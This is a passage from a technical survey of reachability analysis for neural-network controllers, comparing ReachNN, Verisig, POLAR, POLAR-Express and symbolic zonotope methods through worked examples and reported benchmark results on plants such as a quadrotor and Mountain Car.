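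plus ten quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.018. Over this box, the linear terms let the action vary by about 0.43, while the remainder is only 0.036 wide. More than 90 per cent of the action's computed range therefore comes from terms that depend on the state. The quadratic terms contribute almost nothing, so an affine function would have worked nearly as well here.

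### The first evidence from closed-loop tests

Dutta and colleagues ran the method on ten plants with two to four state variables and used polynomials of degree 2 throughout. Nine of the analyses took between 6.5 and 57 seconds. The tenth, a car model with two actions, took 18 minutes, almost all of it in Flow*. Regression took at most 3 per cent of the time. With a network of 500 neurons in two layers, bounding the error took 93 per cent.

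The decoupled chain that failed on all these plants used the same two tools and differed mainly in what the network analysis passed to the plant analysis. Its failure was early evidence that keeping the relation between state and action can determine whether an analysis finishes. The comparison does not measure how much tighter it makes the sets, because the decoupled chain produced no complete results.

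The largest plant was a quadrotor with 17 state variables, which the method followed for ten seconds. This test was easier than the number of variables suggests, because eight of them had exact starting values and the other nine varied by only 0.01. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that large starting sets require either a bigger remainder or a higher-degree polynomial. The computed reachable sets can also grow out of control if trajectories move apart before they converge.

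Huang and colleagues found a similar difference with a controller that mixes ReLU and tanh neurons. Its plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = ux₂² − x₁,

and the task was to prove that the system reaches a small goal region after 35 control steps. With interval bounds on the action, the computed sets grew too large by step 25. ReachNN completed the proof in about ten minutes.

### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials and Lipschitz bounds

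Sherlock's mixed-integer program relies on ReLU being piecewise linear, but ReachNN works with any network that has a known Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. This includes networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons, or a mixture of them.

ReachNN builds its polynomial from the network's outputs on a regular grid. For a function f of one variable on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

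B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. At each x, this is a weighted average of the values at the grid points, and nearby grid points get the most weight. The formula needs no derivatives, so the bends of a ReLU network cause no difficulty. For other intervals one rescales x, and for several variables one multiplies the weights.

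For the controller u = −relu(x) on [−1, 1], the degree-2 grid points are −1, 0 and 1, where the outputs are 0, 0 and −1. The polynomial is −0.25(x + 1)², and its largest error is 0.25, at x = 0.

ReachNN can bound the error in two ways. The first uses a classical theorem to compute a bound from L, the polynomial's degree and the width of the box. With L = 1, as in this example, the bound is 0.71, almost three times the true error. The second method cuts the box into cells and measures the error at the centre of each. Since neither the network nor its Bernstein polynomial changes at a rate above L, the error elsewhere in a cell exceeds the error at its centre by at most L times the cell's diagonal. With 100 cells, this gives a bound of 0.265. Enough cells bring the bound as close to the true error as desired.

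Huang and colleagues tested six plants with four networks each, and ReachNN proved that the goal was reached in 16 of the 24 cases. Sherlock could analyse only the six pure ReLU controllers. Both tools verified all six, but Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds, while ReachNN took 128 to 7,842 seconds.

### Why fitting the whole network scales poorly

ReachNN is slow mainly because of the samples it needs to compute the error bound. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of network inputs, as does the number of polynomial terms. The table applies ReachNN's formulas to a network with L = 10 on a box 0.1 wide in each coordinate. The polynomial has degree 2 in each variable, and the cells are small enough to add at most 0.01 to the error bound.

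| Network inputs | Polynomial terms | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 20,164 |
| 4 | 81 | 1.6 billion |
| 12 | 531,441 | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

Sherlock limits the total degree instead, so a quadratic in 12 inputs has only 91 terms. It also splits the polynomial into parts with few variables before approximating them by linear pieces. But Schilling and colleagues write that, in practice, the network must have few inputs and the polynomial a low degree, and that Sherlock is precise mainly on small input sets. Its mixed-integer program can also become slow when many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

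Both methods must fit a polynomial and bound its error separately for every action, as Trapiello and colleagues point out. This takes time but preserves the relation between actions, because all the polynomials use the same state variables. For example, two thrusters that always cancel each other still cancel in the analysis, except for their remainders.

ReachNN also introduces error because it can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the layers' Lipschitz bounds, as though every layer amplified the same change as much as possible. In the running example, the two layers' constants are √2 and 1/√2, so their product is 1, twice the true value of 0.5. In deeper networks, each layer can multiply the overestimate further.

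Huang and colleagues used samples to estimate the polynomial's actual error on one of their test boxes. The error was around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks. The bounds reported for these controllers were much larger, between 0.009 and 0.02, so most of the remainder came from overestimation in the proof of the error bound.

A large Lipschitz constant can make the analysis fail. For a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, the computed constant was 874.5, and the error bound became too large by the tenth control step. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The second network's constant was 14.7, and the computed sets became much tighter.

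*ReachNN** (Fan, Huang and colleagues) automated this retraining and moved the sampling to a graphics processor, which made the analysis 7 to 422 times faster. In one reach-avoid problem, analyzing the original controller took three and a half hours and returned "unknown", while analyzing the retrained controller took 103 seconds and verified it. The proof applies only to the retrained network, so an engineer would have to install that network in place of the original.

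Faster hardware did not remove the growth with dimension. When *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reran ReachNN* on a plant with four state variables, 16 gigabytes of memory was not enough, and the run had to be moved to a machine with 128 gigabytes. ReachNN* also accepts only controllers with a single action.

### Verisig: turning the network into differential equations

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoid fitting a polynomial to the network. Their method uses a property of the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose derivative is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). If g(t) = σ(tz), then

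dg/dt = z·g(1 − g), g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

Solving this differential equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore evaluates the neuron. For z = 2, the solution rises from 0.5 to 0.88, which is σ(2). Here t is artificial time, and the plant's state does not change during the integration. A similar equation works for tanh, but not for ReLU.

Verisig turns the whole network into a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within each mode and can jump from one mode to the next. Each hidden layer is a mode. At the end of a mode, the system computes the weighted inputs of the next layer and resets the clock. Flow* can then analyse the controller and the plant as a single system. The same Taylor models pass through both, so their polynomials keep the relation between state and action. The only approximation errors are those of Flow*.

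Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must first drive up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one. Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. They divided the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and tried to prove that the car always reaches the top with a score of at least 90. The proof succeeded for 12 pieces, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each. In the last piece, they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88, so loose sets did not cause that failure.

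In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Verisig and ReachNN each verified six of the 12 sigmoid and tanh controllers, though not the same six. Verisig took at most 35 seconds per proof, and ReachNN took at least four minutes. Only Verisig verified the two Tora controllers, and neither tool could verify the controllers with 100 neurons per layer.

Verisig's disadvantage is that its hybrid system is large. A network with N neurons in each hidden layer adds 2N state variables, and each further layer adds a mode. With 100 neurons per layer, a plant with three state variables becomes a system with more than 200. Flow* must also solve a differential equation for every neuron, although a sigmoid has a simple formula. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR avoid both problems by applying Taylor model arithmetic directly to each layer.

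## Layer-by-layer polynomial propagation: POLAR

Fitting one polynomial to the whole network, as ReachNN does, takes a vast number of samples when there are many inputs. POLAR, a tool by Huang and colleagues, instead encloses each neuron's activation function separately, which is easy because the function takes a single number, the neuron's weighted input. It then combines the neurons layer by layer with Taylor model arithmetic. The result is still a polynomial plus a remainder, but the work of approximating a neuron no longer depends on the number of state variables.

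### One control step

At the start of each control step, POLAR represents the current state as a Taylor model p(x₀) + I, where x₀ is the initial state of the run. It then does the following for each layer of the network.

1. It multiplies the Taylor models of the previous layer by the weights and adds the constants, which gives a Taylor model for the input of each neuron. For the first layer, it starts from the Taylor models of the state.
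2. It computes an interval [a, b] that contains the neuron's input.
3. It encloses the activation function on [a, b] in a polynomial of one variable plus an interval.
4. It substitutes the Taylor model of the neuron's input into this polynomial and moves all terms above a fixed degree k into the remainder.

The last layer gives the action as a Taylor model in the same x₀ as the state. POLAR treats the action as an extra variable that stays constant during the step, as DiffReach does. It then encloses the solutions of the plant's differential equation in a series of flowpipes, which are also Taylor models in x₀. The last flowpipe provides the state for the next control step.

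As in ReachNN, one value of x₀ determines both the state and the action. POLAR therefore cannot combine the state from one run with the action from another, except within the remainders.

Huang and colleagues prove that this relation holds at every moment. Substituting a starting state into a flowpipe's polynomial and adding the remainder gives a set that contains the state reached from that starting state. A plain reachable set doesn't show which starting states lead to which part of it. The proof assumes no noise, because with noise x₀ alone would not determine the later states.

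### Taylor expansions in Verisig 2.0

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, also passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. It expands each activation function in a Taylor series around the midpoint of [a, b] and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. The first version of Verisig, which solves differential equations instead, took 1,063 seconds for a controller with three layers of 100 sigmoid neurons. The new version took 196 seconds on one processor core and 51 seconds on 40.

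A Taylor series needs derivatives, and the ReLU has none at zero, so Verisig 2.0 accepts only smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Even for these, a Taylor polynomial can be very inaccurate on a wide interval. For example, the cubic Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid around zero, 0.5 + 0.25z − 0.0208z³, equals −2.5 at z = 6, where the sigmoid is 0.998.

Remainders can also grow quickly from layer to layer, because the remainder of a product of Taylor models depends on the ranges of their polynomials. If several Taylor models together describe a tilted set, the box formed by these ranges is much larger than the set. Ivanov and colleagues reduce this error by preconditioning, which means rotating the coordinates before each layer so that a box fits the set more closely. POLAR uses different polynomials and stores remainders differently.

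### Bernstein polynomials for ReLU

On an interval [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of degree k for the ReLU is

p(z) = Σ relu(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · ((z − a)/(b − a))ⁱ · ((b − z)/(b − a))ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k.

Unlike ReachNN's Bernstein polynomials, this Bernstein polynomial always has a single variable, so it has only k + 1 terms regardless of how many inputs the network has. Its value at each point of [a, b] is a weighted average of values of the activation function on that interval, so it stays within the activation function's range there.

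For a general activation function, POLAR bounds the error of its polynomial approximation by sampling, as ReachNN does. For ReLU, Wang and colleagues give a short algorithm that computes an exact bound without samples. As in CROWN, only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative need an approximation.

The bound for these neurons follows from the shape of the ReLU. The ReLU is convex, and the Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function. The polynomial's slope also stays between 0 and 1. For z < 0, the ReLU has slope 0, so the gap between the polynomial and the ReLU cannot shrink as z rises. For z > 0, the ReLU has slope 1, so the gap cannot grow as z rises. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the gap equals p(0).

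The ReLU thus lies between p(z) − p(0) and p(z). POLAR lowers the polynomial by half of p(0), which centres the remainder on zero:

relu(z) lies in p(z) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

This interval is the smallest possible for the polynomial, because the ReLU touches the upper edge of the enclosure at a and b and the lower edge at zero. On [−1, 1] with degree 2, the polynomial is 0.25(z + 1)², so p(0) is 0.25 and the remainder is ±0.125. Sampling with 100 cells would give a looser remainder of ±0.265, mainly because it centers the interval on the original polynomial, which the ReLU never exceeds.

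With degree 1, the polynomial is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The enclosure is then the same band between two parallel lines that Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor, used. Higher degrees follow the bend more closely, but the remainder shrinks slowly. On [−1, 1], it is ±0.25 for degree 1, ±0.125 for degrees 2 and 3, ±0.094 for degree 4 and ±0.049 for degree 16. For high degrees, halving the remainder requires about four times the degree, because a polynomial is smooth and the ReLU has a corner.

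### Why the more accurate polynomial can be worse

For a smooth activation, POLAR can use either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial. One might expect the more accurate of the two to give the smaller remainder, but Huang and colleagues show that this is not always true. In their example, the input of a sigmoid neuron is 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1, with y in [−1, 1]. They compare two enclosures:

- 0.5 + 0.25z − 0.02083z³, with an error between −0.00008 and 0.00019
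- 0.5 + 0.24855z − 0.004583z³, with an error of ±0.00024

The first is more accurate, but after the neuron's input is substituted, its reported remainder is about ±0.047, compared with ±0.0253 for the second.

The neuron's input already has an error of ±0.1, hundreds of times larger than either approximation error. The polynomial's coefficients determine how much of that error reaches the output, and the second polynomial has smaller ones. But the reported difference seems too large. In both cases the linear term contributes about 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Applying the rules for Taylor models by hand gives the reported figure for the second polynomial but only about ±0.026 for the first. The less accurate polynomial still produces the smaller output error, but by about 2 per cent instead of almost half.

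POLAR therefore tries both polynomials for each neuron and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after substitution. An earlier version always used Bernstein polynomials, and Huang and colleagues could not verify one two-variable system with a sigmoid controller with it, although ReachNN* and Verisig 2.0 could. They attribute the failure to the way Taylor model arithmetic truncates polynomials. Dropping the highest-degree terms of a Taylor polynomial leaves the Taylor polynomial of lower degree. The coefficients of a Bernstein polynomial all depend on its degree, so the truncated polynomial may be a poor approximation. The later version, which chooses between the two, verified the system in 10 seconds.

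### Symbolic remainders inside the network

Each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by its weights, and plain interval arithmetic treats the resulting errors in different neurons as unrelated. Suppose an input has an unknown error e in [−0.1, 0.1], one neuron outputs 0.5e, another outputs 0.4e, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The correct result is 0.1e, which lies in [−0.01, 0.01]. If the tool has already replaced the two outputs with the intervals [−0.05, 0.05] and [−0.04, 0.04], it gets [−0.09, 0.09].

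POLAR postpones this conversion. Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the first layer and Q₁ the matrix of the linear coefficients in its activation polynomials. If the input has the remainder I, the linear part of the layer turns it into Q₁W₁I. POLAR stores the interval vector I and the matrix Q₁W₁ separately, without computing their product. At the second layer it multiplies only the matrices, which gives Q₂W₂Q₁W₁. It evaluates

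QₘWₘ ⋯ Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I

as an interval only after the last layer, m. Effects of opposite sign then cancel in the matrix product.

Each layer also creates a new remainder, J₁, J₂ and so on, from its own approximation errors. POLAR stores each of these with the matrices of the layers that follow. Every layer has to update all the stored matrices, so the number of updates grows with the square of the number of layers. POLAR still has to use ordinary intervals for the nonlinear terms of the activation polynomials, and it adds their contribution to the new remainders.

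In their earlier version, Huang and colleagues show the effect on a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each, and one sigmoid output. The inputs had remainders of at least ±0.1. With standard Taylor expansions, the remainders reached about 10²³ in the first hidden layer, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. With Bernstein polynomials, the final remainder was ±0.132, and adding symbolic remainders reduced it to ±0.069.

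Even that last result preserves little of the relation between input and output. The terms that depend on the starting state change the output by at most about ±0.012, and the remainder is almost six times as large. This Taylor model would be little better than an interval for analyzing the plant.

### How the original loss returns in the remainder

In the running example, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1] during the first step. With degree 1, POLAR encloses them as

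h₁ = 0.5x₀ + 0.25 ± 0.25 and h₂ = −0.5x₀ + 0.25 ± 0.25.

The action is −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = −0.5x₀ ± 0.25. Adding the state x₀ gives 0.5x₀ ± 0.25, so the next set is [−0.75, 0.75]. Reach-LP computes the same set with a lower slope of 0.5.

With degree 2, the two neurons become 0.25(x₀ + 1)² − 0.125 ± 0.125 and 0.25(x₀ − 1)² − 0.125 ± 0.125. The x₀² terms cancel in the action, leaving −0.5x₀ ± 0.125. The next set is [−0.625, 0.625], which is closer to the true set [−0.5, 0.5].

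In both cases the polynomial is exact, and the remainder comes entirely from losing the relation between the neurons. With degree 1, for example, the original lines exceed both ReLUs by the same amount, 0.5 − 0.5|x₀|, at every state. The action depends on the difference between the neurons, so the two errors cancel. But POLAR stores each error as its own interval, so it must allow for one neuron being too high while the other is too low. Symbolic remainders don't help, because each neuron introduces its own new error.

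A second step with degree 1 starts from the state 0.5x₀ ± 0.25. The neurons' inputs now lie in [−0.75, 0.75], and their approximation errors add ±0.1875 to the action:

u = −0.5(0.5x₀ ± 0.25) ± 0.1875 = −0.25x₀ ± 0.3125.

Adding the state gives

x = 0.25x₀ ± 0.5625.

The computed set has radius 0.8125. The true radius is 0.25, and the decoupled analysis gives 2.25.

As in ReachNN, the polynomials of state and action partly cancel, but their remainders add up. If the state is 0.25 higher than its polynomial's value, the controller lowers the action by 0.125. POLAR adds these two errors instead of subtracting one from the other. The decoupled analysis makes the same mistake, but in POLAR it affects only the remainders. Symbolic remainders cannot prevent it because POLAR converts them to an ordinary interval at the network's output, before the plant analysis begins.

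The table continues the calculation for five steps.

| Step | Polynomial part | Remainder | Computed radius | Decoupled radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.28 | 3.31 | 7.59 |

The polynomial part equals the true radius at every step, but by the fifth step the remainder accounts for 99 per cent of the computed radius. In the long run, the remainder grows by a factor of 1.75 per step. The sets of a decoupled analysis that used the same straight lines for the neurons would grow at that rate from the first step. POLAR's sets are eventually a fifth as wide, so the polynomial gives a lasting advantage but does not stop the growth. The decoupled radii in the table grow by a factor of only 1.5 because they are computed from the exact output range, and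 POLAR's radii would exceed them from the eleventh step on.

This example is unfavourable to POLAR because both neurons can switch at every step. If the starting set were [0.5, 1], neither neuron could switch, and POLAR would compute the exact set at each step. A higher polynomial degree makes each new error smaller, but errors from earlier steps would still grow by a factor of 1.5 per step.

Reach-LP does better here, although it discards x₀ after every step. With slope 0.5, its radius is 0.5625 after two steps and 0.24 after five. It represents the whole stored set with a new variable, so any error from earlier steps becomes part of the state used in the controller's affine bounds.

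Verisig 2.0 uses a similar technique, called shrink wrapping. When the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the total range, the tool replaces the Taylor model of the state with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues use, the new model is a box with a new variable for each coordinate. In the running example, this would turn 0.5x₀ ± 0.25 into 0.75y, with y in [−1, 1]. The next step, again with degree 1, would give 0.375y ± 0.1875, which has a radius of 0.5625, as in Reach-LP, because state and action now both depend on the old error through y.

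With several state variables, the new box produced by shrink wrapping loses the relations between the coordinates and the connection to x₀, which brings back the wrapping effect. Ivanov and colleagues warn that shrink wrapping too often can increase the error. The tool therefore has to balance a growing remainder against the loss of useful polynomial terms.

### Tests on a quadrotor

Huang and colleagues' hardest test was a quadrotor problem like the one in the competition, with 12 state variables and the same starting ranges of ±0.4. A network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons updates three actions every 0.1 seconds, and the aircraft must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps. POLAR took 1,271 seconds to prove that it does. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and in the fourth its remainders for the actions reached 10¹⁵.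 NNV ran out of memory in the first step.

Another test involved the orientation of a rotating body, with six state variables and three actions. POLAR computed 30 control steps in about 200 seconds, and its sets stayed close to simulated runs. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps. But the starting set was only 0.01 wide in each coordinate, so the test gives little evidence about large starting sets.

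Huang and colleagues repeated the quadrotor analysis with each of POLAR's additions switched on and off to find out which ones matter. The table shows the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 steps, in thousandths, for Taylor models of degree 4. "Failed" means the analysis did not complete all 50 steps.

| Starting range | Taylor expansions only | With Bernstein polynomials | With symbolic remainders | With both |
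|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| ±0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ±0.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| ±0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 37 |

Symbolic remainders reduced the width by a factor of five to eight, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduced it by about 5 per cent. The analysis needed both on the largest starting set, though POLAR used the Bernstein polynomial for only 3 per cent of the 9,600 neuron evaluations there. Huang and colleagues explain that Taylor and Bernstein polynomials are about equally accurate on narrow intervals, where Taylor's theorem gives a better error bound than sampling. Bernstein polynomials help when a neuron's input range has become wide, which is also when an analysis is most likely to fail.

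This experiment used only sigmoid neurons, so it understates how important Bernstein polynomials are to POLAR, which could not analyse a ReLU network without them.

The additions also shortened the analysis, from 761 seconds with Taylor expansions only to 396 seconds with both additions, for a starting range of ±0.2. Keeping extra matrices and trying two polynomials per neuron takes some computation, but smaller remainders make the rest of the analysis easier.

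The last column shows that the method can deteriorate suddenly. Each of the first two doublings of the starting range makes the remainder three to four times as wide. The third makes it 46 times as wide, and it then takes up almost a third of the target altitude band. With degree 3 instead of 4, the analysis for ±0.4 could not be completed with any combination of the additions. Users therefore have to choose the degree and the time steps carefully, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on Taylor models can be sensitive to such settings.

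The size of the network mattered less. Huang and colleagues also tested POLAR on quadrotor controllers with two to five hidden layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, with a starting range of ±0.05. It verified every controller, and they report that its runtime scaled well with both depth and width.

### POLAR-Express

POLAR-Express, by Wang and colleagues, is a faster version of POLAR. They list the exact error bound for ReLU and parallel computation as the two changes to the algorithm. The bound first appeared in POLAR's entry to the 2022 verification competition, and the published POLAR paper also describes it. However, Wang and colleagues use "POLAR" for the older prototype that bounds ReLU errors by sampling.

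They compare the two versions on a plant with three state variables,

dx₁/dt = x₁³ − x₂, dx₂/dt = x₃, dx₃/dt = u,

known as benchmark 5. Its controller has three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. With the same settings, POLAR took 7.1 seconds and POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, and the sets from POLAR-Express were tighter. This gain came from the new ReLU bound alone, because the time of 1.8 seconds is for a single thread. With 12 threads, the analysis took 2.4 seconds.

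POLAR can process the neurons in a layer in parallel because they depend only on the previous layer. This saves time when each neuron requires a lot of computation. For the quadrotor, 12 threads reduced the time for the network analysis from 809 to 317 seconds. The plant analysis does not run in parallel and took about 200 seconds either way. For the smallest ReLU controllers, coordinating the threads took longer than the calculation, and in one case the network analysis slowed from 0.09 to 0.54 seconds.

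For controllers without ReLU neurons, the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR. Neither multi-threading nor the different treatment of ReLU neurons affects how the remainders of state and action combine in the plant, so the growth in the running example would be the same.

POLAR-Express can also include calculations before and after the network, such as limits on the action. For these limits, it considers three cases: the network's output is below the lower limit, between the limits, or above the upper limit. For each case, it restricts the Taylor model to the starting states that can lead there and applies the corresponding formula. Between the limits, the action keeps its polynomial in x₀. By contrast, Reach-LP's flat lines can remove the link between state and action for the whole set when the action can reach both limits.

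### High dimensions, long horizons and large control steps

POLAR avoids the rapid growth in the number of samples that ReachNN needs, but its polynomials still grow with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to C(n + k, k) terms. At degree 4, that is 15 terms for two variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. Every neuron has such a polynomial. Multiplying two polynomials with 1,820 terms each involves more than three million pairs of terms, and many of the resulting terms go into the remainder.

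The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but only the six for position and velocity had uncertain starting values. The angles and rotation rates started at exactly zero. The polynomials therefore depended on six variables instead of 12, which made them easier to handle. Even so, Wang and colleagues describe POLAR-Express as less efficient on this problem and conclude that current methods still do not scale well to high dimensions.

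They name the length of the control step and the number of steps as the other main obstacles. During a long control step, a nonlinear plant bends the set further before the controller can respond. A polynomial of fixed degree then captures less of the relation to x₀, and the rest goes into the remainder. Over many steps, old remainders keep growing and each step adds a new one. A stabilizing controller makes the remainder larger relative to the polynomial part, because it shrinks the polynomial part along with the true set.

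Ivanov and colleagues point out that once the remainder makes up most of a Taylor model, the analysis behaves like interval analysis. The polynomial still relates state and action to the same x₀, but it describes only a small part of the computed set. To preserve the relation for the rest, the analysis must also represent the errors with variables that state and action can share, as in symbolic zonotopes.

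## Zonotope methods that share symbols between state and action

Symbolic zonotopes assign each error its own symbol. When state and action depend on the same error, they share its symbol, so a tool can combine the two effects before it computes a range, instead of adding them as POLAR does.

### Named unknowns

A zonotope is a set of the form

c + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₚsₚ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each s is an unknown number between −1 and 1. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. An ordinary zonotope consists only of the centre and the generators. Trapiello and colleagues also store an identification number for each unknown, which turns it into a symbol that other sets can share.

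A basic example is s₁ − s₁, where the symbol s₁ ranges over [−1, 1]. A tool that tracks s₁ by name computes the difference as 0, but one that keeps only the two sets computes [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Named symbols solve this dependency problem for every expression that is linear in them.

The relation between state and action is then given by the symbols they share and their coefficients. Suppose the state is s₁ and the action is −0.5s₁ + 0.1s₂. Their sum is 0.5s₁ + 0.1s₂, which has radius 0.6. If the s₁ in the action were treated as independent of the s₁ in the state, the radius would be 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

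*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) distinguishes two ways to add sets: the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other, and the "exact sum", which keeps the dependencies between them. The paper also points out that an algorithm must sometimes remove dependencies to remain correct. For example, a gust of wind at one step does not determine the gust at the next. If both had the same symbol, the analysis could cancel them and miss reachable states, so Trapiello and colleagues create new symbols for the disturbances at every step.

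### Through the network and the plant

For a neuron whose input z lies in [a, b], the method encloses the activation function in

αz + β + γs,

where s is a new symbol that belongs to this neuron. If a ReLU can switch, α = b/(b − a) and β = γ = −ab/(2(b − a)). This is the band between two parallel lines that Fast-Lin and degree-1 POLAR also use, and no other band of this form has a smaller error γ. After the last layer, the action is a weighted sum of the state's symbols and at most one error symbol per neuron.

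The plant works the same way. Sums and matrix products are exact, and each nonlinear function of one variable adds one error symbol. In an example by Trapiello and colleagues, the plant is x' = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with noise w in [−1, 1] and a state x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁. The enclosures are

u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂ and sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄,

and the next state is 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, where s₅ stands for the noise. It lies in [−0.10, 0.80]. If the sine and the action did not share s₁, the interval would be [−0.50, 1.20].

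In the running example, the state starts as x = s₁ and both neurons can switch. Their enclosures are

h₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.25 + 0.25s₂ and h₂ = −0.5s₁ + 0.25 + 0.25s₃.

The action is −0.5s₁ − 0.125s₂ + 0.125s₃. Adding the state gives

x' = 0.5s₁ − 0.125s₂ + 0.125s₃,

with radius 0.75, as in POLAR with degree 1. The difference appears in the second step. The neurons' inputs now lie in [−0.75, 0.75], so the action is −0.5x' plus two new errors of 0.09375 each. Written out in symbols, it is

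−0.25s₁ + 0.0625s₂ − 0.0625s₃ − 0.09375s₄ + 0.09375s₅.

The old errors s₂ and s₃ appear here with the opposite sign to the one they have in the state. Adding the state halves them, just as it halves s₁:

x'' = 0.25s₁ − 0.0625s₂ + 0.0625s₃ − 0.09375s₄ + 0.09375s₅.

The radius is 0.5625, compared with 0.8125 for POLAR. Each further step multiplies the radius by 0.75, so the computed sets converge to zero, as the system does, but more slowly.

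Reach-LP with slope 0.5 gives the same radii in this example, because a one-dimensional set is an interval, fully described by its endpoints. With several state variables, symbols also prevent wrapping. For example, suppose the double integrator has the linear controller u = −0.4p − v and starts with p = s₁ and v = s₂. After one step, p = 0.8s₁ + 0.5s₂ and v = −0.4s₁. After two steps, p = 0.44s₁ + 0.4s₂, which has the exact radius of 0.84. The coupled analysis with boxes gave 1.24.

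### Where reducing the number of symbols cuts the link

Each pass through the network can add one symbol per neuron, so their number grows with every step. Trapiello and colleagues cap the number of symbols. When a set exceeds the cap, the method merges the symbols with the smallest effect on the current set into new, independent ones that enclose their combined contribution.

If the method replaced both symbols in the double integrator after the first step with one new symbol per coordinate, the state would become p = 1.3s₃ and v = 0.4s₄. The next radius of p would be 1.24, the same as with boxes. This replacement would discard how position and speed depend on each other and on the starting state. The link between state and action would remain, because the reduction comes before the next pass through the network and the new action would also contain s₃ and s₄. Even the most severe reduction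 at this point therefore leaves an analysis like Reach-LP.

The link is less secure when the plant model takes several steps while the controller holds its action. Trapiello and colleagues give an example with the steps

x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u,

where x(0) = s₁ and the held action is u = s₂. Symbolically, x(1) = −s₁ + s₂ and x(2) = s₁, which lies in [−1, 1]. Plain sets give [−3, 3]. Now suppose that a reduction after the first step replaces −s₁ + s₂ with 2s₃. The held action is still s₂, so nothing cancels in x(2) = −2s₃ + s₂, and the result is again [−3, 3]. A reduction in the middle of a control period can therefore turn the analysis back into a decoupled one, at least for the symbols it removes.

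### Keeping products: polynotopes

A symbolic zonotope can represent only linear relations. If x = s₁ and u = −0.5s₁, the product xu is −0.5s₁². The square lies in [0, 1], so the method replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5s₂ and obtains −0.25 − 0.25s₂. This gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0], whereas the Jacobian bounds gave [−1, 1]. But the result no longer contains s₁, so if the plant then adds 0.5x², the method can't cancel the two terms and computes a range of [−0.5, 0.5] for a sum that is always zero.

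Symbolic polynotopes, the polynomial extension by Trapiello and colleagues, keep s₁² as a term, so the two squares cancel. They also allow a quadratic enclosure of the ReLU. On [−1, 1] it is

0.5z² + 0.5z + 0.0625 + 0.0625s.

The error is a quarter of the error with parallel lines and half of the ±0.125 that POLAR gets with degree 2. Trapiello and colleagues prove that this error is at most three eighths of the linear error if neither end of the interval is more than twice as far from zero as the other. In the running example, the quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel, and the radius after one step is 0.5625. Each later step multiplies the radius by the same factor.

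As with Taylor models, the number of terms grows from layer to layer, so the method has to limit the degree or the number of terms. The terms it drops become independent errors.

### Experiments with symbolic zonotopes

Trapiello and colleagues tested symbolic zonotopes on 12 problems that use discrete-time versions of five plants from the 2021 verification competition. They ran the method on a laptop and allowed 200 symbols. Without splitting any starting set, the method verified eight problems, showed that three others violate their specification, and left one undecided.

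The method was fast even with very small time steps. For Tora, with a controller of 300 neurons, it computed 20,000 plant steps in 1.5 seconds. For the car-following problem, the analysis took 0.1 seconds with plant steps of 0.1 seconds, and 0.44 seconds with plant steps of 0.001 seconds.

The proofs apply only to the discrete-time models. Trapiello and colleagues replaced each differential equation with Euler steps and did not bound the resulting error, which can be large enough to change whether a system meets its specification. Tora, for example, is unstable and violates its specification with Euler steps of one second, but with steps of 0.01 seconds it is stable and the method verifies it.

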